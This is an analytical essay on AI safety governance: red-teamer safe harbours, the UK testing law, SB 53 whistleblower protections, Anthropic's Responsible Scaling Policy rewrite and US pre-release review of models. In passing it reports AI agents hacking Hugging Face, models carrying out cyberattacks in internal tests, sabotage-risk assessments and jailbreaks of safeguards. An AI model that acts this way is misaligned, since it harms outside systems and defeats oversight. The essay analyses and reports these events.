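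In its disclosure policy, as CyberScoop describes it, Anthropic tells researchers to do only the minimum needed to prove a flaw exists and to notify the company before telling anyone else. Anthropic writes that it supports their right to publish and wants only to coordinate the timing. The effect on researchers depends largely on how long a company can delay publication, and a fixed period such as 90 days would settle that in advance.

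These schemes encourage people to report flaws one at a time. They are less useful to a researcher who wants to compare how often several companies' models fail and publish the results. Developers have the least reason to pay for that work.

### The UK's testing defence

The most far-reaching legislative change is British, and it addresses the risk that companies can't waive. On 12 November 2025 the UK government announced amendments to its Crime and Policing Bill that would let ministers designate AI developers and charities such as the IWF as authorised testers, according to its *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source* (2025). Until then most companies had relied on "indirect and imperfect methods", according to the UK AI Security Institute's *Our approach to tackling AI-generated child sexual abuse material*.

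The bill already contained a narrower power covering tests of tools built to generate child abuse images. The UK government's *Delegated powers memorandum* (2025) explains that the new clauses replaced it with one that also covers extreme pornography and intimate images made or shared without consent. The new power also allows tests of ordinary commercial models, which developers are more likely to be able to fix.

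The bill became law on 29 April 2026. Section 111 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* lets the Secretary of State make regulations that give authorised testers a defence to offences listed in section 112. Testers must be investigating either whether someone made or adapted a technology to create prohibited material, or whether a technology could create it. The listed offences include making indecent images of children, possessing extreme pornography and creating fake intimate images of adults. They don't include computer misuse offences, so a charity that wants to test a company's online model will probably still need the company's permission.

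Both sections came into force on 29 June 2026, but only a power to write regulations took effect. Both Houses of Parliament must approve those regulations, and the Secretary of State must then authorise each tester. As of early December 2026, the public record showed no regulations or authorised testers. More than a year after the announcement, an organisation that ran such a test would apparently face the same legal risk as before, and the defence has not been used, so its use cannot yet be evaluated.

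The Act leaves the safeguards to the regulations as well. The regulations may attach conditions to an authorisation, let ministers suspend or withdraw it, create fines for breaches, and charge testers fees to cover the government's costs. Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2025) records that Lord Hanson, the Home Office minister, promised "strict mandatory operational safeguards", but nothing in the two sections obliges a future minister to provide them. The government said a group of experts would help design rules to prevent leaks, protect sensitive data and look after the researchers' wellbeing.

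Parliament will not vote on individual authorisations, which the Home Office calls "essentially a contractual or regulatory process". Sections 111 and 112 also don't require ministers to name the testers or report their findings. Some secrecy is sensible, because a list of models that fail would help offenders. But the government could safely publish how many organisations it has authorised, how many models they have tested, and how many of the failures developers have fixed. Without those numbers, outsiders could not tell whether the scheme was working.

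AISI expects the government to authorise only "a small number of organisations", which will leave out most academics. That is the right choice for this material, because every extra tester is another place from which images could leak, and the images may show real children's faces. The drawback is that the Act doesn't require anyone to test, so only careful developers will volunteer to test their own models. In January 2026, when an MP or peer asked about compulsory testing, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, pointed to the bill and added that "no option is off the table" (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

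The IWF wants binding rules that would make companies build safer models. It assessed 6,310 illegal AI-generated images in the first half of 2026, 40% more than in the whole of 2025, according to Free Press Journal's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (2026). Testing before release would prevent only some of these images. As AISI points out, offenders can download open models and run them on their own computers, where the developer's checks on the original no longer apply. Permission to test also doesn't guarantee access. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* says that even AISI had to negotiate for the newest models after the White House reportedly asked two developers to hold them back until a US review.

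Section 72 of the Act makes it an offence, punishable by up to five years in prison, to make, possess or supply a tool designed to generate child abuse images. The government's legislation website still marks the section as not in force. Once it is in force, anyone who keeps such a tool to study it will need a defence. The section has its own defences for crime prevention, the intelligence agencies and the communications regulator Ofcom, but a tester would have to prove in court that one of them applied. The government could avoid this by having the testing regulations ready before section 72 takes effect.

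### Employees who deal with outside evaluators

Outside evaluators often depend on staff who can explain a company's internal records. Those employees may have confidentiality duties that the evaluators do not, and they can lose their jobs.

California's SB 53, a law on frontier AI developers that took effect in January 2026, protects some people who test AI systems. It covers employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not retaliate against them for reporting a violation of SB 53 or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. Catastrophic risk means, roughly, a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in one incident. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who reports through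 it.

The employee has to make the report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with power to investigate. A non-profit evaluator is not on that list, even if the company invited it in. The harm threshold also excludes many problems that a safety researcher would want to raise before anyone can show that they are catastrophic.

A dispute at OpenAI has since shown why the list of recipients matters. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI let two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, examine internal records about the incident. Around the start of October, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Two of them had worked on the investigation, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

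Korbak, who was OpenAI's main technical contact for METR, wrote that the company told him it was firing him for how he had communicated with METR. He said it gave no details and put nothing in writing, and added, "talking to METR was my job." He believes the real reason was his warnings that the company was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning. Balesni wrote that OpenAI said he spoke too much to outside safety organisations, which he took as an accusation of leaking intellectual property. He denies sharing any. Wang wrote that the dismissals signalled to remaining staff that they could be next if they raised concerns or worked closely with outsiders. *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (The Indian Express, 2026) quotes all three.

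OpenAI rejects this account. In a statement on 9 October, its research leaders said a thorough investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information" and a significant breach of trust beyond what the three described in their open letter. They denied that the company had ever dismissed anyone for raising concerns, and said many of its researchers work productively with outside safety groups. They also said OpenAI was finalising contracts with outside assessors and agreed with the letter on keeping models monitorable. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'* reports that the company generally keeps employment matters private and declined to argue the details in public. A spokesperson had earlier told the *Wall Street Journal* that the three mishandled information "outside established company procedures",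 as quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*.

The public evidence isn't enough to tell who is right. OpenAI has not described the breach, and the three can't disprove an accusation whose details they say they never received. An employer can have good reasons for silence, such as privacy or a possible lawsuit. An employee can also break a disclosure rule in good faith, because explaining a security incident to an evaluator means sharing sensitive information, and people may disagree about how much the evaluator needs.

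A court might learn more about the dismissal. If an employee suing under SB 53 shows that a protected report contributed to their dismissal, the employer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. OpenAI would then have to show a judge its evidence. But Korbak's conversations with METR would not count as protected reports, and his internal warnings would count only if they met the law's definition of danger.

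Companies could prevent much of this by agreeing in writing, before an evaluation starts, what the contact person may share and who decides doubtful cases. The evaluator should have a copy, so that a later dispute doesn't depend on one side's memory of a phone call. Legislators could expand the list of protected recipients to include evaluators whom a company has formally engaged, without protecting disclosures of trade secrets unrelated to safety.

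Congress may change the rules before California does. Anthropic's draft federal bill would protect whistleblowers and borrows language from California's AI laws, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reports that the rival FRONTIER Act would replace state frontier-safety laws with federal ones. Employees could lose the protection they have now unless the act includes an equivalent.

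### Whether a safe harbour shelters bad actors

Critics of safe harbours worry that anyone caught misusing a model will claim to have been doing research. Longpre and colleagues reply that protection would depend on how people behaved, not on what they called themselves. A company could still sue someone who sold stolen data or kept a flaw secret. HackerOne likewise excludes research done for extortion and tells people to ask first if they are unsure.

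This is a good answer for the legal half of the proposal, because a promise not to sue honest testers does very little for a criminal, whose conduct would not qualify. It is a weaker answer for the technical half. If a developer stops suspending accounts whose users claim to be doing research, a misuser may get dangerous output, such as instructions for a weapon, long before anyone examines the claim, and winning a lawsuit afterwards would not undo that.

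Four kinds of condition could reduce that danger, and they place different burdens on honest testers.

| Condition | Effect on a bad actor | Cost to an honest tester |
|---|---|---|
| Prior authorisation | Reviewers can refuse access before any harm | Waiting, and possible exclusion of people without connections |
| Conduct rules | Anyone who breaks them loses protection afterwards | Uncertainty, especially if the company alone judges good faith |
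| Disclosure duties | The developer gets time to fix a flaw before others exploit it | Silence for the agreed period, or longer if the company controls publication |
| Independent review of suspensions | Filters stay on, and reviewers restore only accounts they find legitimate | No access until the reviewers decide |

Independent review looks like the best compromise, but it is hard to do well because misusers may far outnumber researchers. Suppose a company suspends 1,000 accounts in a month, ten of them belong to honest researchers, and everyone appeals. If the reviewers restore all ten but also wrongly restore just 2% of the rest, about 20 misusers regain access. Asking researchers to register a short plan before they start would help, since few misusers will have filed one. Longpre and colleagues sketch a scheme of this kind, with a registration step and an appeal.

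Prior authorisation makes sense where a single leak could do lasting harm, so it suits the UK's tests for child abuse images and OpenAI's programme on biological risks. Requiring it for all tests would return control to developers, who could turn away their critics without giving a reason. Conduct rules and a fixed disclosure period are enough for a study of whether a chatbot gives biased answers or bad medical advice, provided that someone other than the developer decides whether the researcher followed them.

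## Anthropic's change to its safety commitments

A company can usually withdraw a safe harbour it has offered researchers. Anthropic made a larger promise in its Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, and withdrew the central part of that promise in February 2026. The policy is a safety framework, a developer's published account of the dangerous capabilities it tests for and the safeguards those capabilities require. Anthropic adopted it voluntarily and judged its own compliance.

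### The original rule

The policy consisted of if-then commitments. If a model reached a capability threshold, such as being able to help people with basic scientific training make a biological weapon, Anthropic had to have a specific set of safeguards, called an AI Safety Level (ASL), in place. Anthropic defined ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail but left ASL-4 and above largely undefined until it knew more about the models that would need them (Anthropic, 2026).

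Under Anthropic's 2023 policy, work would stop if the safeguards were not ready. Anthropic wrote that the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models", as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy dangerous models without adequate safeguards.

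A footnote in the policy also contained an escape clause. Williams and Freund describe how it broadened in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis published by the research organisation GovAI. In 2023, Anthropic could loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless rival was about to cause a global catastrophe. From the second version, in October 2024, Anthropic could loosen them if a rival was about to pass one of the thresholds without equivalent safeguards.

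Anthropic missed some of its own requirements in the first year. Anthropic (2026) lists on its policy updates page a round of tests that finished three days late and others that lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability. It then extended the interval between tests from three months to six because the shorter interval had led teams to favour frequent tests over thorough ones. That reason is sensible, but Anthropic was relaxing a deadline it had itself missed.

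### What the May 2025 safeguards achieved

In May 2025 Anthropic activated ASL-3 safeguards because it could no longer show that its newest model was safe without them. The main safeguards against misuse were classifiers, separate AI models that screen requests and answers and block those related to chemical or biological weapons.

Holden Karnofsky, who had advised Anthropic on the policy since 2024 and led the 2026 rewrite, believes the company would not have made its models so resistant to jailbreaks (prompts that get around safeguards) without a public commitment. The work needed help from many departments with other priorities. Engineers had to run the classifiers on every product, sales staff had to deal with customers whose harmless requests were blocked, and someone had to decide who deserved an exemption. A public commitment backed by the company's leaders gave them a reason to cooperate.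 Karnofsky is judging his own employer, and even he is unsure that the result was worth the effort.

Williams and Freund count 11 more companies that followed with similar frameworks. Lawmakers in California, New York and the EU drew on those frameworks. Some developers also built classifiers against biological weapons.

However, Anthropic disclosed in August 2026 that its bioweapon classifiers had been off for 133 million exchanges with contractors over 11 months, according to Constantin (2026) in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. A rule requiring departments to cooperate on the public products had not ensured that anyone checked the internal route the contractors used.

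The effect on security was also mixed. Anthropic concentrated on protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, partly by limiting how fast data could leave its network. Karnofsky thinks this was a reasonable bet, but he worries that it drew effort away from the many small, dull fixes that protect a company against all kinds of attack. In the month it activated ASL-3, Anthropic also narrowed the security standard to exclude sophisticated insiders. The company argued that someone seeking a weapon was more likely to use a jailbreak than a stolen model. That may be true, but outsiders could not tell whether Anthropic changed the standard because it understood the risk better or because it wanted the standard to match the security it already had.

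### Why nobody would want to declare a threshold crossed

Anthropic had expected thresholds to work like tripwires, but they turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so Anthropic couldn't argue that the risk was low, but passing didn't show that the risk was high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results were unclear, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished.

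Ambiguity matters more when the answer is expensive. Karnofsky's account of the incentive runs roughly as follows:

1. At the next thresholds, the policy implied safeguards strong enough to stop state-backed hackers.
2. Anthropic's leaders thought models might well reach those thresholds within two years. Karnofsky saw no way to build the safeguards by then without pausing development, perhaps for years, or slowing it almost as much.
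3. Declaring a threshold crossed would therefore do the company great damage while its rivals carried on.
4. Declaring it not crossed would cost nothing that anyone could see.
5. The tests could not settle the question, so the answer depended on the judgment of people whose employer would pay for one of the two answers.

A simple calculation shows how strong this incentive can be. Suppose the company would lose 80 units by declaring that its model has crossed a threshold and pausing, and 100 units in blame and damage by missing a real crossing. If the pause would prevent the second loss, the company gains by declaring only when it is more than 80% sure that the model has crossed. If a missed crossing would do 1,000 units of damage to everyone, including the company, the public would want a declaration once the probability passed 8%. If declaring only meant publishing an awkward report, at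 a loss of 5 units, the company would declare once the probability passed 5%.

Karnofsky says he felt this pressure but does not think Anthropic made any unreasonable calls. The public record fits his description. In a notice on 10 February 2026, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research. It admitted that ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and took more subjective judgment than it wanted. Despite its determination, it published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, and METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed an unredacted version. Two weeks after the notice, Anthropic abolished the threshold in its new policy.

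A company can remove such an incentive either by making the consequence lighter or by giving the decision to someone who doesn't bear it. Anthropic mostly chose the first option.

### What changed in version 3.0

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) took effect on 24 February. In it, Anthropic separates what it will do regardless of what its competitors do from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

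| | Version 2.2 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards not ready at a threshold | Pause, subject to the escape clause | No general duty to pause |
| Models that could help novices make known chemical or biological weapons | ASL-3 safeguards | The same or better, whatever rivals do |
| Security against theft by states | Expected at the next level, though never clearly defined | Recommendation to the industry |
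| Model that could replace a junior AI researcher | A written case that the company has reduced the risks to an acceptable level | No separate threshold |
| Model that could dramatically speed up AI research | Stronger safeguards, largely undefined | Company carries out its own safety goals; a "strong argument" for safety is a recommendation |

The existing safeguards stayed in place, so the change affects how Anthropic will handle more dangerous models in future. It still promises to delay if it has a clear lead in building a "highly capable" model, roughly one that could double the pace of AI progress. It also promises to delay if all its serious competitors can show that they have contained catastrophic risk and Anthropic cannot yet match them. If a rival finds a better safeguard that costs no more, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, but won't necessarily delay.

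Williams and Freund point out that both versions of the policy depended on what rivals did, but they had different starting points. Under the old policy, Anthropic started with strict safeguards and could relax them if rivals lagged. Now it starts with weaker safeguards and strengthens them if rivals strengthen theirs or if Anthropic is well ahead. Tillipman made a similar complaint about the Pentagon's waiver board, where the person who wants the safeguard now has to make the case for it.

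Anthropic replaced the pause with two kinds of document. One, the Risk Report, is due every three to six months and covers all the company's public models and any internal ones that pose significantly greater risks. For each threat, Anthropic estimates the risk that remains after its safeguards and explains why the benefits justify it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who runs the policy, approve the report and send it to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that has no financial stake in Anthropic and helps choose its directors. If the argument for going ahead rests largely on other companies' models being dangerous too, the board and the trust must also approve it.

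The Frontier Safety Roadmap lists nonbinding goals with target dates, which are meant to be hard but achievable. Karnofsky expects embarrassment and poor performance reviews to be enough of a penalty for missing them.

External review could correct the company's judgment. A reviewer without financial or close personal ties to Anthropic gets a nearly complete Risk Report, has 30 days to comment, and may publish anything that isn't confidential, including criticism. But Anthropic is required to commission a review only if a report covers a highly capable model and leaves out so much that readers can't judge its conclusions. Insiders decide whether a model is highly capable, so they still have an incentive, though a weaker one than before, to decide that it isn't.

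### Four revisions in under five months

Anthropic had revised the policy four times by July. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), apparently the latest version, records each revision.

Version 3.1, in April, made clear that the company could still choose to pause when the policy didn't require it. Version 3.2, later that month, was the most useful because it gave the trust the power to request an external review at any time and to approve the reviewers. In May, version 3.3 redefined the threshold for new kinds of biological and chemical weapons. The threshold now depends on whether a well-funded team could use the model in place of one of the few hundred experts in the world who could design such a weapon. This is more specific than the earlier test of whether a model could "significantly help" the team.

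Version 3.4, in July, required Anthropic to disclose, at least in general terms, every redaction in a public report. It also required Anthropic to give the complete report to at least 200 staff, rather than to everyone with regular clearance. This protects secrets as the company grows, but fewer employees can notice if the public version is misleading.

Anthropic changed its threshold for automated AI research in both April and July. A model now crosses it if Anthropic's models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed for reasons that plausibly include automation. The second test would not be met if AI tools made research three times as fast as it would otherwise be but a chip shortage kept the overall pace of progress steady. Anthropic reasonably argues that a steady trend gives little reason to expect runaway progress.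 But the threshold also triggers mandatory external review and the promises to delay, so with each change Anthropic is also revising when those obligations apply to it.

### What Anthropic delivered

Anthropic has published its Risk Reports on schedule, the first with the new policy in February and the second, *Risk Report* (2026), in August. In the second, the company raised its rating for one category of risk from "very low" to "low" after its models carried out cyberattacks during internal tests, according to SC Media's *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering* (2026). It also disclosed two unreleased models, one of which its staff used heavily. These facts, like the contractor gap, were unwelcome ones for Anthropic to publish, so the reports do more than promote the company.

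Outside reviews have been fewer and more critical. METR, the first outside group to check Anthropic's reasoning, did so in a review that the policy did not require. It examined one section of the February report, on the risk that AI might automate research, where Anthropic had argued that the risk of catastrophe was very low. METR published its findings in May in two versions, the second of which took account of changes that Anthropic planned to make. That updated version, *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (METR, 2026), found that the report did not adequately support its claim that the risk was very low, though this doesn't mean the risk was high.

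According to thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), the trust had not used its new power to request a review of the August report. Claude, Anthropic's own model, reviewed one risk assessment in the August report, but that is no substitute for an independent review. Some outside scrutiny came from METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), for which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR assess the risks from AI agents they used internally.

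The results on the Roadmap are mixed, but they are easy to follow because Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) keeps the old wording of each goal next to its outcome.

| Goal | First target date | Outcome by 19 October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Study how data retention affects safety | 1 April 2026 | Finished on 29 March; no follow-up goal |
| Start ambitious security research | 1 April 2026 | Started; a later deadline for the first phase moved from 15 May to 30 September, then "broadly achieved" |
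| Find jailbreaks better than outside bounty hunters do | 1 January 2027 | Finished on 6 October 2026 |
| Check training and behaviour against Claude's published principles | 1 October 2026 | Partly met, then retired |

The jailbreak result is the strongest. Anthropic gave an automated system the same eight questions as its paid outside testers and ran it against three generations of classifiers. The system beat the best human answer in 23 of the 24 combinations of question and classifier, and matched it in the other. It took a day or two, while the humans had taken weeks or months.

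The delay to the security research shows the flexibility that Karnofsky wanted. Anthropic moved people from an experiment with isolated networks to the ordinary security fixes that he feared it had neglected. The retired goal is harder to judge. Anthropic stopped one check on training data because the check found nothing that existing reviews had missed, and few organisations remove redundant steps. But Anthropic also admitted testing its safety arguments less thoroughly than intended, and it withdrew the goal 18 days after the deadline.

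Anthropic (2026) has since added goals on policy, including a proposal due on 15 December for giving independent evaluators deeper access to AI companies.

### The case against the company

The first complaint is that people relied on the promise. Some say that Anthropic's employees repeatedly told them the policy bound the company, and that others chose careers on that understanding. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz credits Anthropic with announcing the change openly, but argues that the company broke promises and has made future agreements between AI companies and governments harder. Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself, but replies that the policy was always open to revision and that he has seen few specific accounts of who promised what to whom.

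That reply leads to the second complaint, that a commitment doesn't bind a company that can revise it away. The board can approve a new version after consulting the trust, and Anthropic can publish it on the day it takes effect. Anthropic needs no outsider's permission, whereas a medical-device maker with an approved change plan must ask the FDA before lowering its pass mark. Karnofsky says the rewrite took a year of effort, so the policy isn't easy to change in practice, but outsiders can't see that difficulty. A notice period of, say, 90 days for any change that loosens the policy would let them object before it took effect, and would cause few problems unless the company needed to loosen the policy quickly.

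The third complaint is that Anthropic sets its own goals, grades its own progress, rates its own risks and decides what to redact. Williams and Freund describe this as the company grading its own homework. They suggest easy additions, such as a minimum budget for the Roadmap's safety goals, or board approval before Anthropic releases models above a certain capability.

They nonetheless mildly favour the new policy overall. They disliked it at first, mainly because dropping the commitment to pause makes it more likely that Anthropic will release a model with unacceptable risks. They changed their minds because they had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and they preferred honesty about this to a promise it would not keep. They also value the reports on internal models, which no other leading developer was publishing in a structured way. They still fear that other companies will copy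 the weaker promise without the reports.

Other observers judged the change more harshly. The blogger thezvi reports that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely believe it broke its commitments, and that some now consider any AI company's safety promises worthless. Many expect Anthropic to make some effort on safety, but not enough to interfere much with its business plans. This report is based on impressions, not a survey. A loss of trust would make Anthropic's remaining promises less useful, because rivals will match a promise only if they believe it.

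### When one developer's restraint reduces the risk

Anthropic's main defence is that if a careful developer pauses while others carry on, the least careful developers set the pace, and the careful one loses influence and the ability to do safety research. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told *Time* that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

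Whether that is right depends on the kind of risk. Suppose a careful developer's models have a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year and a rival's have a 3% chance, independently. The chance that at least one developer's models cause a catastrophe is then about 4.9%. If the careful developer pauses and the rival carries on as before, the risk falls to 3%, so pausing alone helps. The pause increases the total risk only if it raises the rival's risk above 4.9%, for instance because the rival gains the careful developer's customers and staff and grows faster.

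This arithmetic applies to accidents inside a company, such as a model sabotaging the training of its successor. Misuse is different, because someone who wants help with a weapon needs only one model that will give it. A developer that is six months ahead can keep the capability out of reach for those six months, but its restraint does almost nothing once a rival offers an equally capable model without safeguards.

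The argument is much stronger against a long pause than against a safeguard that rivals can afford to copy. Anthropic introduced the ASL-3 safeguards alone, at what it calls reasonable cost, and some rivals adopted similar ones. Even for a pause, Anthropic writes that the situation it fears "has not yet arisen".

Supporters of the old commitment believed that a pause might also have prompted governments to act, because a company that gave up revenue out of fear of its own model would be hard to ignore. Karnofsky expects that in the present political climate a pause would instead make Anthropic look alarmist and make it easier for its competitors to raise money, since the evidence of danger would probably be ambiguous. Both predictions are guesses, because no company has tried such a pause.

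They also disagree about what the rivals want. If every developer would prefer a joint slowdown to a race, each could promise to stop if the others do, and Anthropic's remaining promises are partly conditional in this way. Karnofsky thinks some competitors would treat any pause as an opportunity. In that case conditional promises achieve little, because one company's refusal to join releases all the others from their promises. Only a rule that covers everyone would then work, and voluntary agreements such as the White House Accord of September 2026 fall short of that.

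Williams and Freund therefore argue that Anthropic's logic requires it to push harder for regulation. Anthropic has moved in that direction. In June, Anthropic (2026) proposed legal duties for frontier developers, including tests for catastrophic risks and outside evaluation. By 15 January 2027, it plans to publish options for governments to influence the pace of AI development, or explain why it has not.

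Until such rules exist, restraint by one company does the most good when that company is clearly ahead. Anthropic still promises to delay in that case, but only if it has "clear evidence" that no competitor will soon catch up. It will rarely have such evidence, because other companies keep models secret. Anthropic could make the promise much more useful by stating how many months count as a lead and letting an outside evaluator estimate its lead.

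## US government review of AI models before release

Anthropic rewrote its safety policy in February 2026 without needing permission, but in June the US government forced it to withdraw its two newest models three days after launch. The Trump administration had mostly left AI companies alone until models became very good at hacking. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes one of the withdrawn models, Claude Mythos 5, as better at finding and exploiting software flaws than all but the most skilled human experts.

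### The order of 2 June

President Trump signed the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) on 2 June. He gave officials 60 days to develop classified tests of how well AI models can hack and to set a threshold above which the director of the National Security Agency would designate a model a "covered frontier model".

In the same 60 days, officials had to work with developers to design a voluntary framework. Under it, a developer could ask whether its model was covered, give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing the model with other trusted partners, and help choose those partners. The hope was that operators of critical infrastructure, such as power grids, could use the model to repair their software before attackers had access to it.

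The 30-day period was a compromise. A draft in May had allowed up to 90 days, and some in the industry wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). Under the order, the period comes before release to trusted partners, so the public could wait longer than 30 days. Some news reports, such as Engadget's *OpenAI gets permission to roll out GPT-5.6 to the public*, instead describe it as 30 days before public release.

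Trump added that nothing in this part of the order authorised "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) observed that the order was voluntary in form but created a substantial structure for reviewing models. The disclaimer applied to only one section of the order and did not change agencies' existing legal powers, including the Commerce Department's power over exports.

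### Nineteen days without Fable 5

On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for the public. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small number of trusted organisations for defensive security work, under a programme called Project Glasswing.

On the evening of 12 June, the government barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic employees, from using either model, wherever they were. Fortune (2026) reported that the Commerce Department had used export controls. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off access for everyone.

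Officials had learned that researchers at Amazon had found a way around some of Fable's safeguards against misuse for hacking. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic complained that the government's letter gave no details of the concern. It argued that the flaw was minor and that applying the same standard to every developer would stop nearly all new releases. It later reported that several weaker models, including some from other companies, could do what Fable had done in Amazon's tests.

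The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also blocked more harmless requests from programmers. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, quoted in the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76*, wrote that the government had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5". That approval is hard to reconcile with an order that disclaimed requiring approval before release.

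The suspension looks like a wrongful block, although most of the public evidence comes from Anthropic, which had a strong incentive to play the flaw down. Anthropic says government researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If the old ones were that strong, Anthropic could probably have kept Fable available while adding the new filter.

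The case for cutting off Mythos is even harder to see. Its users were already vetted and faced fewer safeguards, so a way past Fable's safeguards was no new reason to stop them. They were using the model to defend software, and the government did not let any of them resume until 26 June. Officials may have had another reason, but they did not state it in the letter.

### GPT-5.6 and the request nobody could refuse

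On 26 June, two weeks after the directive, OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 models to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) says the government had asked it to start with this limited release, and that such a process should not become "the long-term default". According to Techopedia, Lutnick had reportedly phoned OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to warn against a public release without prior approval.

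The Commerce Department approved the launch after its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) ran more tests, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 launches Thursday after a delay forced by the U.S. government*. OpenAI released the models to the public on 9 July. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had made "many changes" after talks with the administration and called the government's technical abilities "impressive", according to Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026). His remarks are some evidence that the review involved real examination, though he has good reason to be polite because OpenAI will soon need approval for its next model.

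| | Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|
| What the government used | Export-control directive | Request |
| When it acted | Three days after public release | Before public release |
| Who had access in the meantime | Nobody | A small group of partners |
| Wait for general access | 19 days | 13 days |
| Known changes | New filter, with more false alarms | "Many changes", not described |

OpenAI's way of delaying a model was better. OpenAI could use the preview to learn whether its safeguards interfered with normal work, while Anthropic's customers had spent three days building on a model that became unavailable overnight.

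### How voluntary review became approval

The June order was meant to make pre-release review optional for developers, but within a few weeks review became something close to a licensing requirement, for three reasons.

In June the government had not finished the framework, so developers had no published criteria to meet. A company could not show that its model passed and could only keep answering questions until officials were satisfied.

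Officials also had no deadline for a decision. The order limits the government's early access to 30 days but does not specify what happens if officials still have doubts after that. Under a voluntary scheme, the company could release its model anyway, but after 12 June companies knew that the Commerce Department could take a model off the market in an evening.

Officials also faced the same lopsided incentive as drug regulators. Congress would blame them if criminals attacked a hospital using a model the officials had cleared, but not if holding a model back delayed software firms in finding their own security flaws.

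### Dean Ball's objection

Dean Ball, who worked on AI policy in the Trump White House, argued against this arrangement in late June in Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done*. He had an interest in the outcome, as he described OpenAI as his "future (but still not current) employer" and is affiliated with Fathom, an organisation that promotes the private auditing he recommends. He calls the government's security concerns legitimate, blames people who spent the previous year dismissing them, and does not oppose all regulation.

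Ball argues that the order created compulsory licensing but called it voluntary, and that not even the administration knew what a company had to do to get a licence. He expected officials to refuse every request for general release until they had a standard. He was proved wrong within two weeks, when they cleared both Fable and GPT-5.6 before the framework was finished. But his complaint about unclear requirements still holds, because other companies could see from those two cases that approval was possible, but not how to get it.

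He also doubted that the government had the expertise to write a good standard soon. The administration had hired someone who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic to run CAISI, then fired him within days, and CAISI's staff had reportedly been under a stop-work order for much of the crisis. This is hard to reconcile with Altman's praise, though CAISI could have been idle in the spring but become useful by July.

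Part of Ball's argument is that developers recover much of the cost of a frontier model in the few months before rivals catch up, so each week of delay is expensive. If that period lasts four months, the 13 days GPT-5.6 spent in preview would take up about 11% of it, a full 30 days about a quarter, and the 90 days in the May draft nearly three-quarters. The loss would be smaller if the government also delayed rivals, and it matters to the public mainly if it leads companies to build fewer useful products. Still, the difference between 14 and 90 days is large enough to explain why the industry fought over it.

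Ball's better argument is about safety. Developers learn where safeguards are too weak or too strict by watching many people use a model, and they can't do that if nobody has access to it. He also fears that if only a few approved organisations have the best AI, power will concentrate among those who already have plenty, including the government that approves them.

### The case for acting on incomplete evidence

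The argument for acting quickly starts with the fact that some harms are irreversible. A company can restore a suspended model within a day, but nobody can recall stolen medical records, or a working attack once criminals have shared it. According to the Center for AI Safety, the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (the United States, the UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) warned in June about AI's cyber risks, saying "the timeline is not years, it is months". The warning was about AI in general, not Fable, but officials who had just read it would naturally take a report of a broken safeguard seriously.

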